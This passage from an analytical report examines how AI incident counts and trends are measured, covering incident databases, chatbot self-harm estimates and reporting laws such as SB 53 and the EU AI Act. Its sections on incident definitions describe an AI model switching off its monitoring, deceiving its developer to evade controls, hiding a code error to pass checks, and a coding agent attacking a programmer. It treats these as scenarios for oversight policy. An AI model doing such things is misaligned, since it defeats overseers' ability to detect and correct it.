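The American crash reports for driverless cars go further by including version numbers, so readers can tell an updated report from the original. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's labels are provisional in practice, because its developers have not finished checking them, but a user who downloads a severity rating could easily take it as final.

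A provisional label would be most useful for cases like the strike on the school in Minab. In November 2026 an editor could have listed it as a provisional incident, noted that AI's role was disputed, and set a review date. If the Pentagon later ruled out a role for AI, the editor could change the status to "rejected" and keep the original entry, the date of the change and the reason. Keeping rejected entries would let people count how often early classifications turn out to be wrong, though it would make the list less tidy.

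## How definitions and reporting change measured trends

Saved versions of a dataset show how a count grew, but they are little help if compilers used a completely different method for the earlier years, as they did for American unemployment. The modern figures come from a household survey that began in 1940. Economists pieced together the earlier ones from censuses, industry records and state reports. In the combined figures, unemployment is about 50% more volatile between 1900 and 1930 than after 1948. The San Francisco Fed (1989), a regional arm of the American central bank, noted that people might take the greater stability after 1948 as a sign that economic policy had worked.

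### Making good data bad

In *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* (1986), Christina Romer argued that most of the change came from the method. She couldn't survey the households of 1910 to improve the old figures, so she recalculated the modern figures using the older, less accurate method and compared them with the old ones.

The old figures came from the economist Stanley Lebergott, who had good information for census years and had to estimate the years in between. He worked roughly as follows:

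1. He estimated the labour force (everyone who has a job or wants one) by drawing straight lines between censuses for each group of people.
2. In construction, manufacturing and trade, he mostly assumed that employment rose and fell in step with output.
3. He subtracted employment from the labour force and counted the rest as unemployed.

Both assumptions exaggerate slumps, because firms keep some workers they don't currently need, and some people who lose their jobs stop looking for another. Suppose 100 people out of a labour force of 105 have jobs, so unemployment is 4.8%. Output then falls by 6%. If employment also falls by 6%, 11 of the 105 are unemployed, or 10.5%. But if firms lay off only three people and one of them stops looking for work, seven out of 104 are unemployed, or 6.7%. Lebergott's error was smaller than this because he inferred employment from output in only part of the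 economy.

Romer pretended that she had post-war employment figures only once a decade, or every five years for manufacturing, and filled the gaps using Lebergott's method. She did this five times, starting the imaginary censuses in a different year each time, from 1948 to 1952, in case one set of census years was unusual. The table sets the volatility of the true post-war figures at 100.

| Unemployment figures | Volatility |
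|---|---|
| 1900–1930, old method | 150 |
| Post-war, modern method | 100 |
| Post-war, old method (average of five versions) | About 135 |

Volatility appears to have fallen by a third when the first two rows are compared, but by only about 10% when the comparison uses the two rows based on the old method. The average rise in unemployment during a slump was slightly larger in the rebuilt post-war figures than before 1930. Year-to-year changes were still about 30% smaller after the war, but that is only half the decline in the mismatched figures.

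The same test gave a similar result for industrial production. In *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?*, Romer (1986) compared 1866–1914 with 1947–82. When she used the same method for both periods, less than half of the apparent stabilisation remained. The early indexes had given too much weight to materials and half-finished goods.

Other economists disputed her conclusions. David Weir reanalysed the original unemployment data and found a calmer post-war economy, and Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon found the same with new estimates of pre-1929 output. Romer tested the old method on the post-war economy, so her results show how it affected the figures for years before 1930 only if firms and workers behaved in much the same way then. She had some evidence of this for manufacturing, but almost none for construction and trade. She also produced corrected unemployment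 figures for the earlier years, but warned readers not to rely on their exact values. She later compared the assumptions behind her revised series with those behind the older ones in *New Estimates of Prewar Gross National Product and Unemployment*.

### Two crisis lists with opposite trends

The direction of a trend in banking crises can depend on which list is used. The table counts the crisis years in two periods of equal length, using the dates that Chaudron and de Haan compared for the United States, Japan, Norway and Turkey.

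| List | 1984–1991 | 1992–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 13 | 8 |
| Laeven and Valencia | 2 | 5 |

Crises become rarer on one list and more common on the other. Much of the difference comes from the American savings and loan crisis, which lasts eight years on Reinhart and Rogoff's list and one on Laeven and Valencia's. The lists differ widely on all four countries, so this is an extreme case, but a study of a few countries could easily run into the same problem.

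### What goes into a count

With AI incidents, the number of events on record depends on more than the compiler's rules:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting propensity

The table shows what can happen to an imaginary AI product.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 12 | × 0.6 |
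| Harmful events | 200 | 360 | × 1.8 |
| Share that a database records | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 36 | × 3.6 |

The database has more than three times as many incidents in the second year, although each use of the product is 40% less likely to cause harm. The public still suffers more harm overall, so someone planning support for victims would use the total of 360, while someone deciding whether the product has become safer would use the rate of 12.

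American companies filed 1.9 times as many driverless-car crash reports for 2025 as for 2024, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 3.3 times as many miles, up from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

The weak point is the mileage for 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated by scaling up the total published by Waymo, the largest operator, using Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two possible shares, 49% (of miles driven) and 68% (of crash reports). The lower share gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher one gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the fall looks real, provided that companies reported crashes equally thoroughly in both years.

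Reporting propensity is harder to estimate because it combines several steps. Mengesha and colleagues explain that somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. If each of these six steps succeeds 80% of the time, the database records 26% of incidents. If each succeeds 90% of the time, it records 53%, so modest improvements at every step can double the count.

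For AIM, "entries per event" describes the last term better than "share of events recorded", because its software can create several entries for one event.

A reporting problem that stays the same doesn't affect the trend. If a database records 5% of incidents every year, its count is far too low but grows at the right rate. But reporting habits change. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. By one estimate, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or consumer group. If that share had risen to 7.3%, it could explain the whole increase with no rise in the number of victims. The FBI's annual report for 2025 was also the first with a section on the use of AI in cybercrime, and it attributed about 4,400 of the investment complaints to frauds that mentioned AI. A chart of that category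 would start from nothing in 2025, regardless of when the frauds began.

### The latest counts

| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 2024 | 233 | Incidents accepted by human editors, including near harm |
| AIID | 2025 | 362 | The same |
| AIM | January 2026 | 435 | Incidents that software finds in the news, without hazards |
| AIM | Monthly average, six months to January 2026 | 326 | The same |

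These figures come from Stanford HAI's 2026 index. The AIID count rose by 55% in 2025, almost the same as the 56.4% rise that Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives for 2024. AIM records about 11 times as many incidents a month as the AIID does. The gap would be wider if AIM's figures included hazards. In mid-2026 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

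Rising charts of AI incidents often share a source, so they don't necessarily confirm one another. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) uses numbers from the AI Index, which gets them from the AIID. AIM is more independent, but it and the AIID both depend mainly on the press, so a surge of interest in AI among journalists would raise both counts.

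The AIID's incident counts may not be comparable from one year to the next. The database opened in 2020, so people added all earlier incidents in hindsight. Its rules about variants date from 2022, and a repeat filed as a variant doesn't add to the incident count. A small group makes most of the submissions, so a year's total could change noticeably if a few very active contributors join or leave.

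AIM's count depends on its language models and on the news service that supplies the articles, and a change to either could make earlier and later counts incomparable. Because of its four-day processing window, AIM will also tend to produce more entries from the same number of events if newspapers begin to follow AI stories for weeks instead of days.

A survey reported in the same index gives a different impression. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked businesses about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025. In both years 8% reported any, but among those businesses the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey is a useful check because it doesn't depend on journalists, but it covers a different kind of event. A company would probably not report a stranger's deepfake scam as its own incident. The survey also left out China.

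### Checking the press against crash reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the AIID can reveal a trend that better data would confirm. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The paper compares monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of driverless-car incidents in the AIID.

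The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, and the correlation was not statistically significant at any shift of up to six months.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the level and direction of each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would produce 9.7%. That gives a Cohen's kappa of

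(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

which is barely better than guessing. More than half of the months had no incident in the AIID at all, although companies reported collisions to California in every one of them.

The clearest mismatch involves Cruise, a driverless taxi company. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But incidents in the AIID were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone relying on the AIID would have seen no sign that a large source of crashes had just disappeared.

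The test is somewhat unfair to the AIID because the two series cover different things. California's reports concern cars being tested in one state. The AIID series also includes incidents elsewhere and a few that aren't driverless crashes, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if journalists covered every crash. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74. The exact figures may need correcting, though an error of that size seems unlikely to make such a weak relationship strong.

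### One set of incidents, several trends

Abraham and colleagues had only 75 AIID incidents over more than ten years, and the direction of the trend depended on how they arranged the incidents.

| How they built the series | Trend |
|---|---|
| By date of report | Falling |
| By date of incident, using a model designed for counts | Rising by 44% about every three years |
| By date of incident, using a straight line | Flat |
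| By date of incident, giving severe incidents more weight | Rising, but not quite statistically significant |
| Incidents per million miles in California, late 2020 to late 2024 | Falling, but not statistically significant |

Whether a series uses incident dates or report dates matters so much because the two were 170 days apart on average. That average comes mostly from a few very late reports. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that about half were shorter than two and a half weeks. Nowcasting can correct recent months for late entries, but it doesn't settle which date to use for the rest of the series.

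The last row comes closest to measuring safety, but it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded faster in Texas or Arizona, crashes there would raise the rate, but the miles driven there would not be counted. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growing use of the cars rather than growing danger. They may well be right, and the national crash reports for 2024 and 2025 support this explanation, but the AIID figures are too sparse to show it.

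### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts, not a formula alone, should judge whether a type of AI harm is spreading or under control. The panels would use incident records, statistics and their own knowledge, much as public health officials do when they declare the phase of an epidemic while case counts are incomplete.

To show how this might work, they read the AIID's California records as an expert would. They left out Tesla, because people were supervising its cars. They reasoned that companies try not to make their cars more dangerous, so the risk to the public depends mainly on how many miles the cars drive. They then looked for signs of expansion and found three turning points:

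- February 2016, when the first incident involving a Waymo car showed that the cars had arrived on California's roads
- June 2022, when a crash showed that Cruise was operating there
- October 2023, when Cruise withdrew

They think two of these match important shifts in the official collision data. This is a sensible way to interpret limited evidence, and an expert would never have mistaken Cruise's withdrawal for a rise in danger.

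This exercise is weak evidence that expert panels work, though. Abraham and colleagues chose not to use the official data, but they had already analysed it, and the history of Cruise is well known. They also assumed that the cars were not becoming more dangerous, which is something a monitoring system is supposed to find out. They acknowledge that the method identified changes in how widely companies used the cars, not changes in the underlying risk. A stronger test would give several experts the press records for an area where they don't know the official figures, ask each for a separate judgement, and compare the answers with the figures and with one another.

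### Deepfakes and the trouble with GitHub stars

There are no compulsory reports of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), and no equivalent of vehicle mileage to compare incident counts against. Public demand for a verdict on the trend is still strong. In early 2026 a post on the AIID's blog described fraud using deepfakes as "now a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline presented the post's findings as those of a study.

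Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted the stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark. They halved each star's weight every two years, since old software falls out of use. They also adjusted for media attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake".

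After these adjustments, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023. Changing several settings, including how quickly the stars lost value, did not remove the jump.

All those tests still used stars to measure exposure, and stars are a poor measure of use. A programmer who stars a project and never runs it counts as much as a criminal who uses it every day. People who make deepfakes with a commercial app or a chatbot don't count at all, so the millions of images people made with Grok would not have changed this measure. A large shift from free software to commercial apps would look like a rise in harm per use.

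The measure can mislead in the other direction too. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period the study compared. But the number of stars had also risen, so the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether deepfakes had become less dangerous relative to their use or whether the number of stars had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

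The adjustment for media attention is just as uncertain. A typical rise in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the margin of error runs from about 15% fewer to about four times as many. Incidents could also cause searches to rise. When fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, many people presumably searched for "deepfake" because of the incident. Adjusting for searches would then remove some of the real harm from the measured trend, as well as the effect of publicity.

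The final label was also a matter of judgement. The six-phase scheme that Abraham and colleagues used for cars would class the period since March 2022 as "mitigated", but they called it "unmitigated" because they had seen no evidence that any outside action had permanently reduced the risk. Their choice is defensible, but the two labels could lead a politician who saw nothing else to opposite conclusions about the same data.

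### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure exposure more directly in their study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The table shows their database counts for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Harms that software attributed to the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
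| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

The third row shows the risk of adding up a database's contents automatically. Almost the whole increase comes from two composite entries, which describe a general problem instead of a particular case. One was about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various kinds of harm. The software counted large numbers in both entries as harms, so the increase is not evidence that chatbots did thousands of times as much damage in 2025 as in 2024.

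The individual cases are more informative, and they tripled in both databases. But there are so few that one lawsuit or one determined reporter could have changed the result. Most harmful conversations never become public, so Mengesha and colleagues turned to a different method:

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
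2. They took 0.15% of these users as having a conversation about suicide or self-harm in a given week, a figure that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT in October 2025.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. Based on OpenAI's tests, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
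|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this fraction, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion is correct.) By this estimate, chatbots became safer for each person who consulted them, even though more people got a harmful response.

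### Testing the chatbot estimate

The estimated fall in harm per conversation doesn't depend on the 0.15% figure, which is part of the estimates of both exposure and harmful conversations and cancels out when one is divided by the other. The figure is easy to doubt, since OpenAI published it for one product in late 2025 and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot for two years. In one survey, the share of American adults who used chatbots for health information doubled between 2024 and 2025. If the share who discussed suicide or self-harm also doubled, from 0.075% in 2024, exposure would have grown sixfold and harmful conversations by a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.7, but harm per conversation would have fallen by the same amount.

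The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the third step, which relies on OpenAI's tests of its own models. OpenAI ran those tests on difficult conversations, so the models probably did better in ordinary ones. That would make the 2.4 million and 4 million figures too high, but it would not change the trend if the tests overstated the problem equally in both years.

Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much as ChatGPT. A fairly pessimistic assumption is that they all went on responding badly 60% of the time. If so, and if ChatGPT handled 65% of the conversations in 2025, harm per conversation would still have fallen, but to about 0.71 of its earlier level instead of 0.57.

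An average can also hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the well-known suicides blamed on chatbots involved teenagers. Many teenagers use services that let them talk to invented characters, and the largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. OpenAI's tests don't measure how those characters respond.

The yearly totals also hide changes within each year. On these assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The number rose steeply until July 2025, as more people used chatbots, and then dropped when OpenAI's models improved. Someone who compared only the yearly totals would think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025, when by the same figures it had already shrunk.

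Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence in the result "medium". When they allowed for errors in all four totals, they gave a weight of 59% to the finding that use rose while harm per conversation fell, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. They treated the errors as independent, although all four totals use the same user numbers and the same 0.15%, so these percentages are less meaningful than the simple tests above.

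### Checking a claim about a trend

To show that AI incidents are rising, a compiler should use the same sources, the same definition, the same kind of date and the same way of merging events for every year in the comparison. If a database gains contributors or starts to draw on more newspapers, its compiler could publish a second count, limited to incidents reported by a group of newspapers that stays the same throughout the period. That count would be smaller, but a rise in it would be better evidence of a real increase. It could still rise because editors at those newspapers became more interested in AI.

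If a database's definition of an incident has changed, its editors can use Romer's method and recount recent events under the old definition. Suppose a database records 200 incidents in one year, adopts a broader definition, and records 360 the next. The editors recount the second year under the old definition and find 250. Incidents rose by 25% under a constant definition, and the new definition multiplied the count by another 1.44. The editors don't need to recount everything, since a random sample would give a good estimate. But if the new definition is narrower than the old one, the database needs to have kept its rejected submissions, because some of them would have counted before.

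If the claim is about safety rather than total harm, it also needs a denominator, meaning a measure of exposure. The denominator should cover the same places, products and dates as the incidents. Where none exists, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no verdict if the plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. They reached no verdict on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms or on deepfake investment scams because nobody knows how many attempts fail.

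Even without data on AI use, researchers can calculate how much use would have to grow to account for a rise in incidents. The AIID's total rose by 55% in 2025. If reporting habits stayed the same and AI use grew by more than 55%, harm per use fell on average. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million to 850 million during the year, so chatbot use probably grew by more than 55%. For software that screens job applicants or sets credit limits, there may be no public figure for growth in use.

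## Using incident definitions to trigger safety action

A company with 72 hours to report an incident can't decline to give a verdict for lack of good data, as a researcher studying a trend can. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI model has switched off part of the system that monitors it. This could be a bug, or the model could have been evading supervision. The company's logs might show which, but it has to decide before anyone has studied them properly. It also has an incentive to avoid telling a regulator that its main product is out of control.

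A definition that triggers a duty therefore has to work with data the company already has, and an outsider should be able to detect when a company applies it dishonestly.

### Four sets of rules

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
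| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In force, but probably with little to apply to |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; five for a cybersecurity breach; two for critical infrastructure | In use by companies that signed it |

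California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only a handful of companies have built.

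The EU's definition is much broader. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Since August 2, 2026, Article 73 has applied this definition to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. But under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not take effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates suggest that companies have little or nothing to report under Article 73 until then. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the delay occurred because technical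 standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

Since August 2025, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report them "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice specifies this as a number of days. Signing the code is voluntary (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused), but the duty applies even to companies that don't sign.

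In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI incidents. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government.

### Whether anyone has to be hurt

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require harm.

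| Category | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No |

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

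Because of these conditions, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report that spies have stolen a powerful model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet. The developer would have to report the theft if the spies later used the model to injure someone, but by then the state could do little about it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered thefts that gave evidence of an increased risk, even without an injury. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four categories almost word for word.

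Harm that exceeds the threshold may still not qualify. The Binance thieves took more than six times the $1 billion threshold, but people planned and directed the theft, so it probably wasn't a crime that a model committed without human oversight. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than twice as many people as the definition of catastrophic risk requires, but the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and Anthropic's chief executive says a human makes the final decision.

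Only the fourth category could apply to the engineer's discovery, and only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides a mistake in its code to pass an automatic check has arguably deceived its developer, but two honest safety teams could easily disagree about whether the risk of 50 deaths has materially increased.

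### When the clock starts

A short deadline has little effect if the company can choose when it starts. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has, whichever comes first.

Suppose a monitor flags strange behaviour on March 1. On March 4 the safety team writes in an email that the model probably evaded its controls, and on March 25 a formal investigation confirms it. In New York the report would be due on March 7. In California it would be due on March 19 if a well-founded suspicion counts as discovery, or on April 9 if only confirmation does. New York's wording is better for this purpose because an investigator can find the March 4 email and ask why nobody acted on it.

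The EU combines a causal test with a deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or finds a reasonable likelihood that it did, and in most cases no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A company still investigating the cause on day 15 has to report anyway. It can submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

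Article 73 also requires the company to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This protects the evidence. It also gives a company a reason to report before the deadline if it wants to fix a dangerous fault immediately.

### Conditions that could stop a model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to report incidents, but not to stop using the model involved. Under the EU's rules, the company must investigate and correct the problem, and the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures.

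SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it lets them choose the response. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have mainly tied safeguards to what a model can do in tests. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* has clearer conditions based on events. If xAI learns of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, it may notify the police. It will cut off the accounts of people using its systems in the event. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, it will temporarily shut the system down.

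These steps are sensible, but each one depends on xAI deciding that the step's condition has been met. An outsider would find it hard to show that xAI should have shut a system down and didn't.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

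A reasonable argument for going to court is that blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars, and a government might be tempted to use the power against a company it disliked. But the word "imminent" is a problem, because a government might have good evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon without knowing of anyone who was about to try. By the time it could name a plot and a date, blocking the model might be too late.

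### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether criteria like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields to write eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
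2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
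6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

They then tried the criteria on ten cases and varied the details to see what would change the result.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' misuse of Claude; the Grok images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites designed to get propaganda into chatbots' training data |
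| Alert (share information) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The alleged plotters in India wanted to make a biological poison, a danger that the third criterion should catch before anyone dies. But nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the first criterion and was discarded before the third could apply. An assessor who is unsure about AI's role in something this serious should probably keep the case open rather than discard it.

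In the school shooting case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. Gomez and colleagues exclude the case because AI was a possible way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. That follows from their rules, but a government trying to prevent shootings would surely want to know about the case.

The test is fairly weak evidence that the eight criteria work. It covered only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. The researchers also wrote the criteria, chose the cases and decided which results were correct. They couldn't measure how often the criteria raise false alarms because they had no list of incidents that independent experts had already sorted.

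Some of the scoring is also hard to follow. The paper reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots reached no higher than level 3 on its severity scale in any single category of harm, yet both escalated at a step that requires level 4. The assessors seem to have judged the accumulated harm to be worse than the scale's written descriptions allowed. They may well have been right, but a company that didn't want to report could have stopped at level 3.

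### Why existing rules miss incidents

The paper is more convincing about the weaknesses of existing laws, because readers can check its claims against the legal texts. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause incidents to go undetected.

Some triggers require confirmed harm even though the danger appears earlier. A developer may see its model help someone design a weapon but never find out what that person did next. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues favor acting before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

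They name SB 53's deception category as the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, but the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks like another, since it includes the theft of model weights. SB 53's duty to report weight theft requires death or injury. They describe it as also covering property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions.

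Another pattern is judging incidents one at a time. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no equivalent of the EU financial rule that treats repeated failures with the same cause as one incident. Judged separately, millions of Grok images could each fall below a threshold even if their total effect was severe.

Other thresholds are too vague or too high to be useful. Before a company can report a breach of fundamental rights, it has to work out which EU laws are relevant and what a breach of each would look like in its own data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to understand, but they exclude, for example, a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users.

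Finally, the laws assume that an incident starts at some point. Gomez and colleagues use "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no distinct start or end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed warning signs of serious mental health problems. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to undermine people's control over their own beliefs or decisions. The proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Counting harm like this as an incident would set off the trigger every day, so people would ignore it, while excluding it would mean nobody has to report it.

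### Triggering on a change from normal

Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on abnormal changes in harm. Banks already handle fraud this way: they expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things. They would then monitor those harms continuously and report any spike, sustained rise or crossing of a fixed threshold.

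Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70,000 of them (0.07%) show warning signs. Suppose also that the company would have to report if this rate rose 20% above its average over the previous 12 months. If a new version raised the rate to 0.09%, the company would report within weeks, without having to prove that the chatbot harmed any particular person.

But if the rate rises by 2% every month, it will always be about 13% above the average of the previous year, because the average rises too. The trigger never goes off, although the rate doubles in about three years. A fixed baseline would solve this problem, but it would still miss growth in the number of users. If that number doubles and the rate stays at 0.07%, the number of people showing warning signs doubles to 140,000 without setting off the trigger.

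A trigger therefore needs to depend on both the rate and the number of users. Mengesha and colleagues sort trends by both and assign a different response to each combination.

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | "Escalating": urgent attention | "Concentrating": targeted protection |
| Harm per use is falling | "Mitigating": close monitoring | "Receding": continue as before |

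A government might also want a ceiling on total harm, since the total can rise even when the trend is "mitigating". A trigger that responds only to increases takes the present rate as its baseline, so if 0.07% is already too high, it won't fire unless the rate rises further.

Most of the necessary data belong to private companies. If each company sets its own baseline, a company that starts with a dangerous product gets the most lenient trigger.

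### The pandemic bonds

A very precise trigger can also fail, as the World Bank found with its pandemic bonds. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if a serious epidemic occurred. The money would then go to poor countries, along with payments from related insurance contracts. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were roughly these:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
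- At least 250 people had died, or 2,500 for the largest payment.
- At least 20 people had died in a second country.
- Confirmed cases were still growing across the countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.

The conditions turned out to be slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Official start of the COVID-19 outbreak for the bonds |
| January 30, 2020 | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
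| Late February | Deaths pass 2,500 |
| March 11 | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| March 24 | The twelve weeks are over |
| March 31 | All conditions are met |
| Mid-April | The firm that makes the calculation confirms the result |

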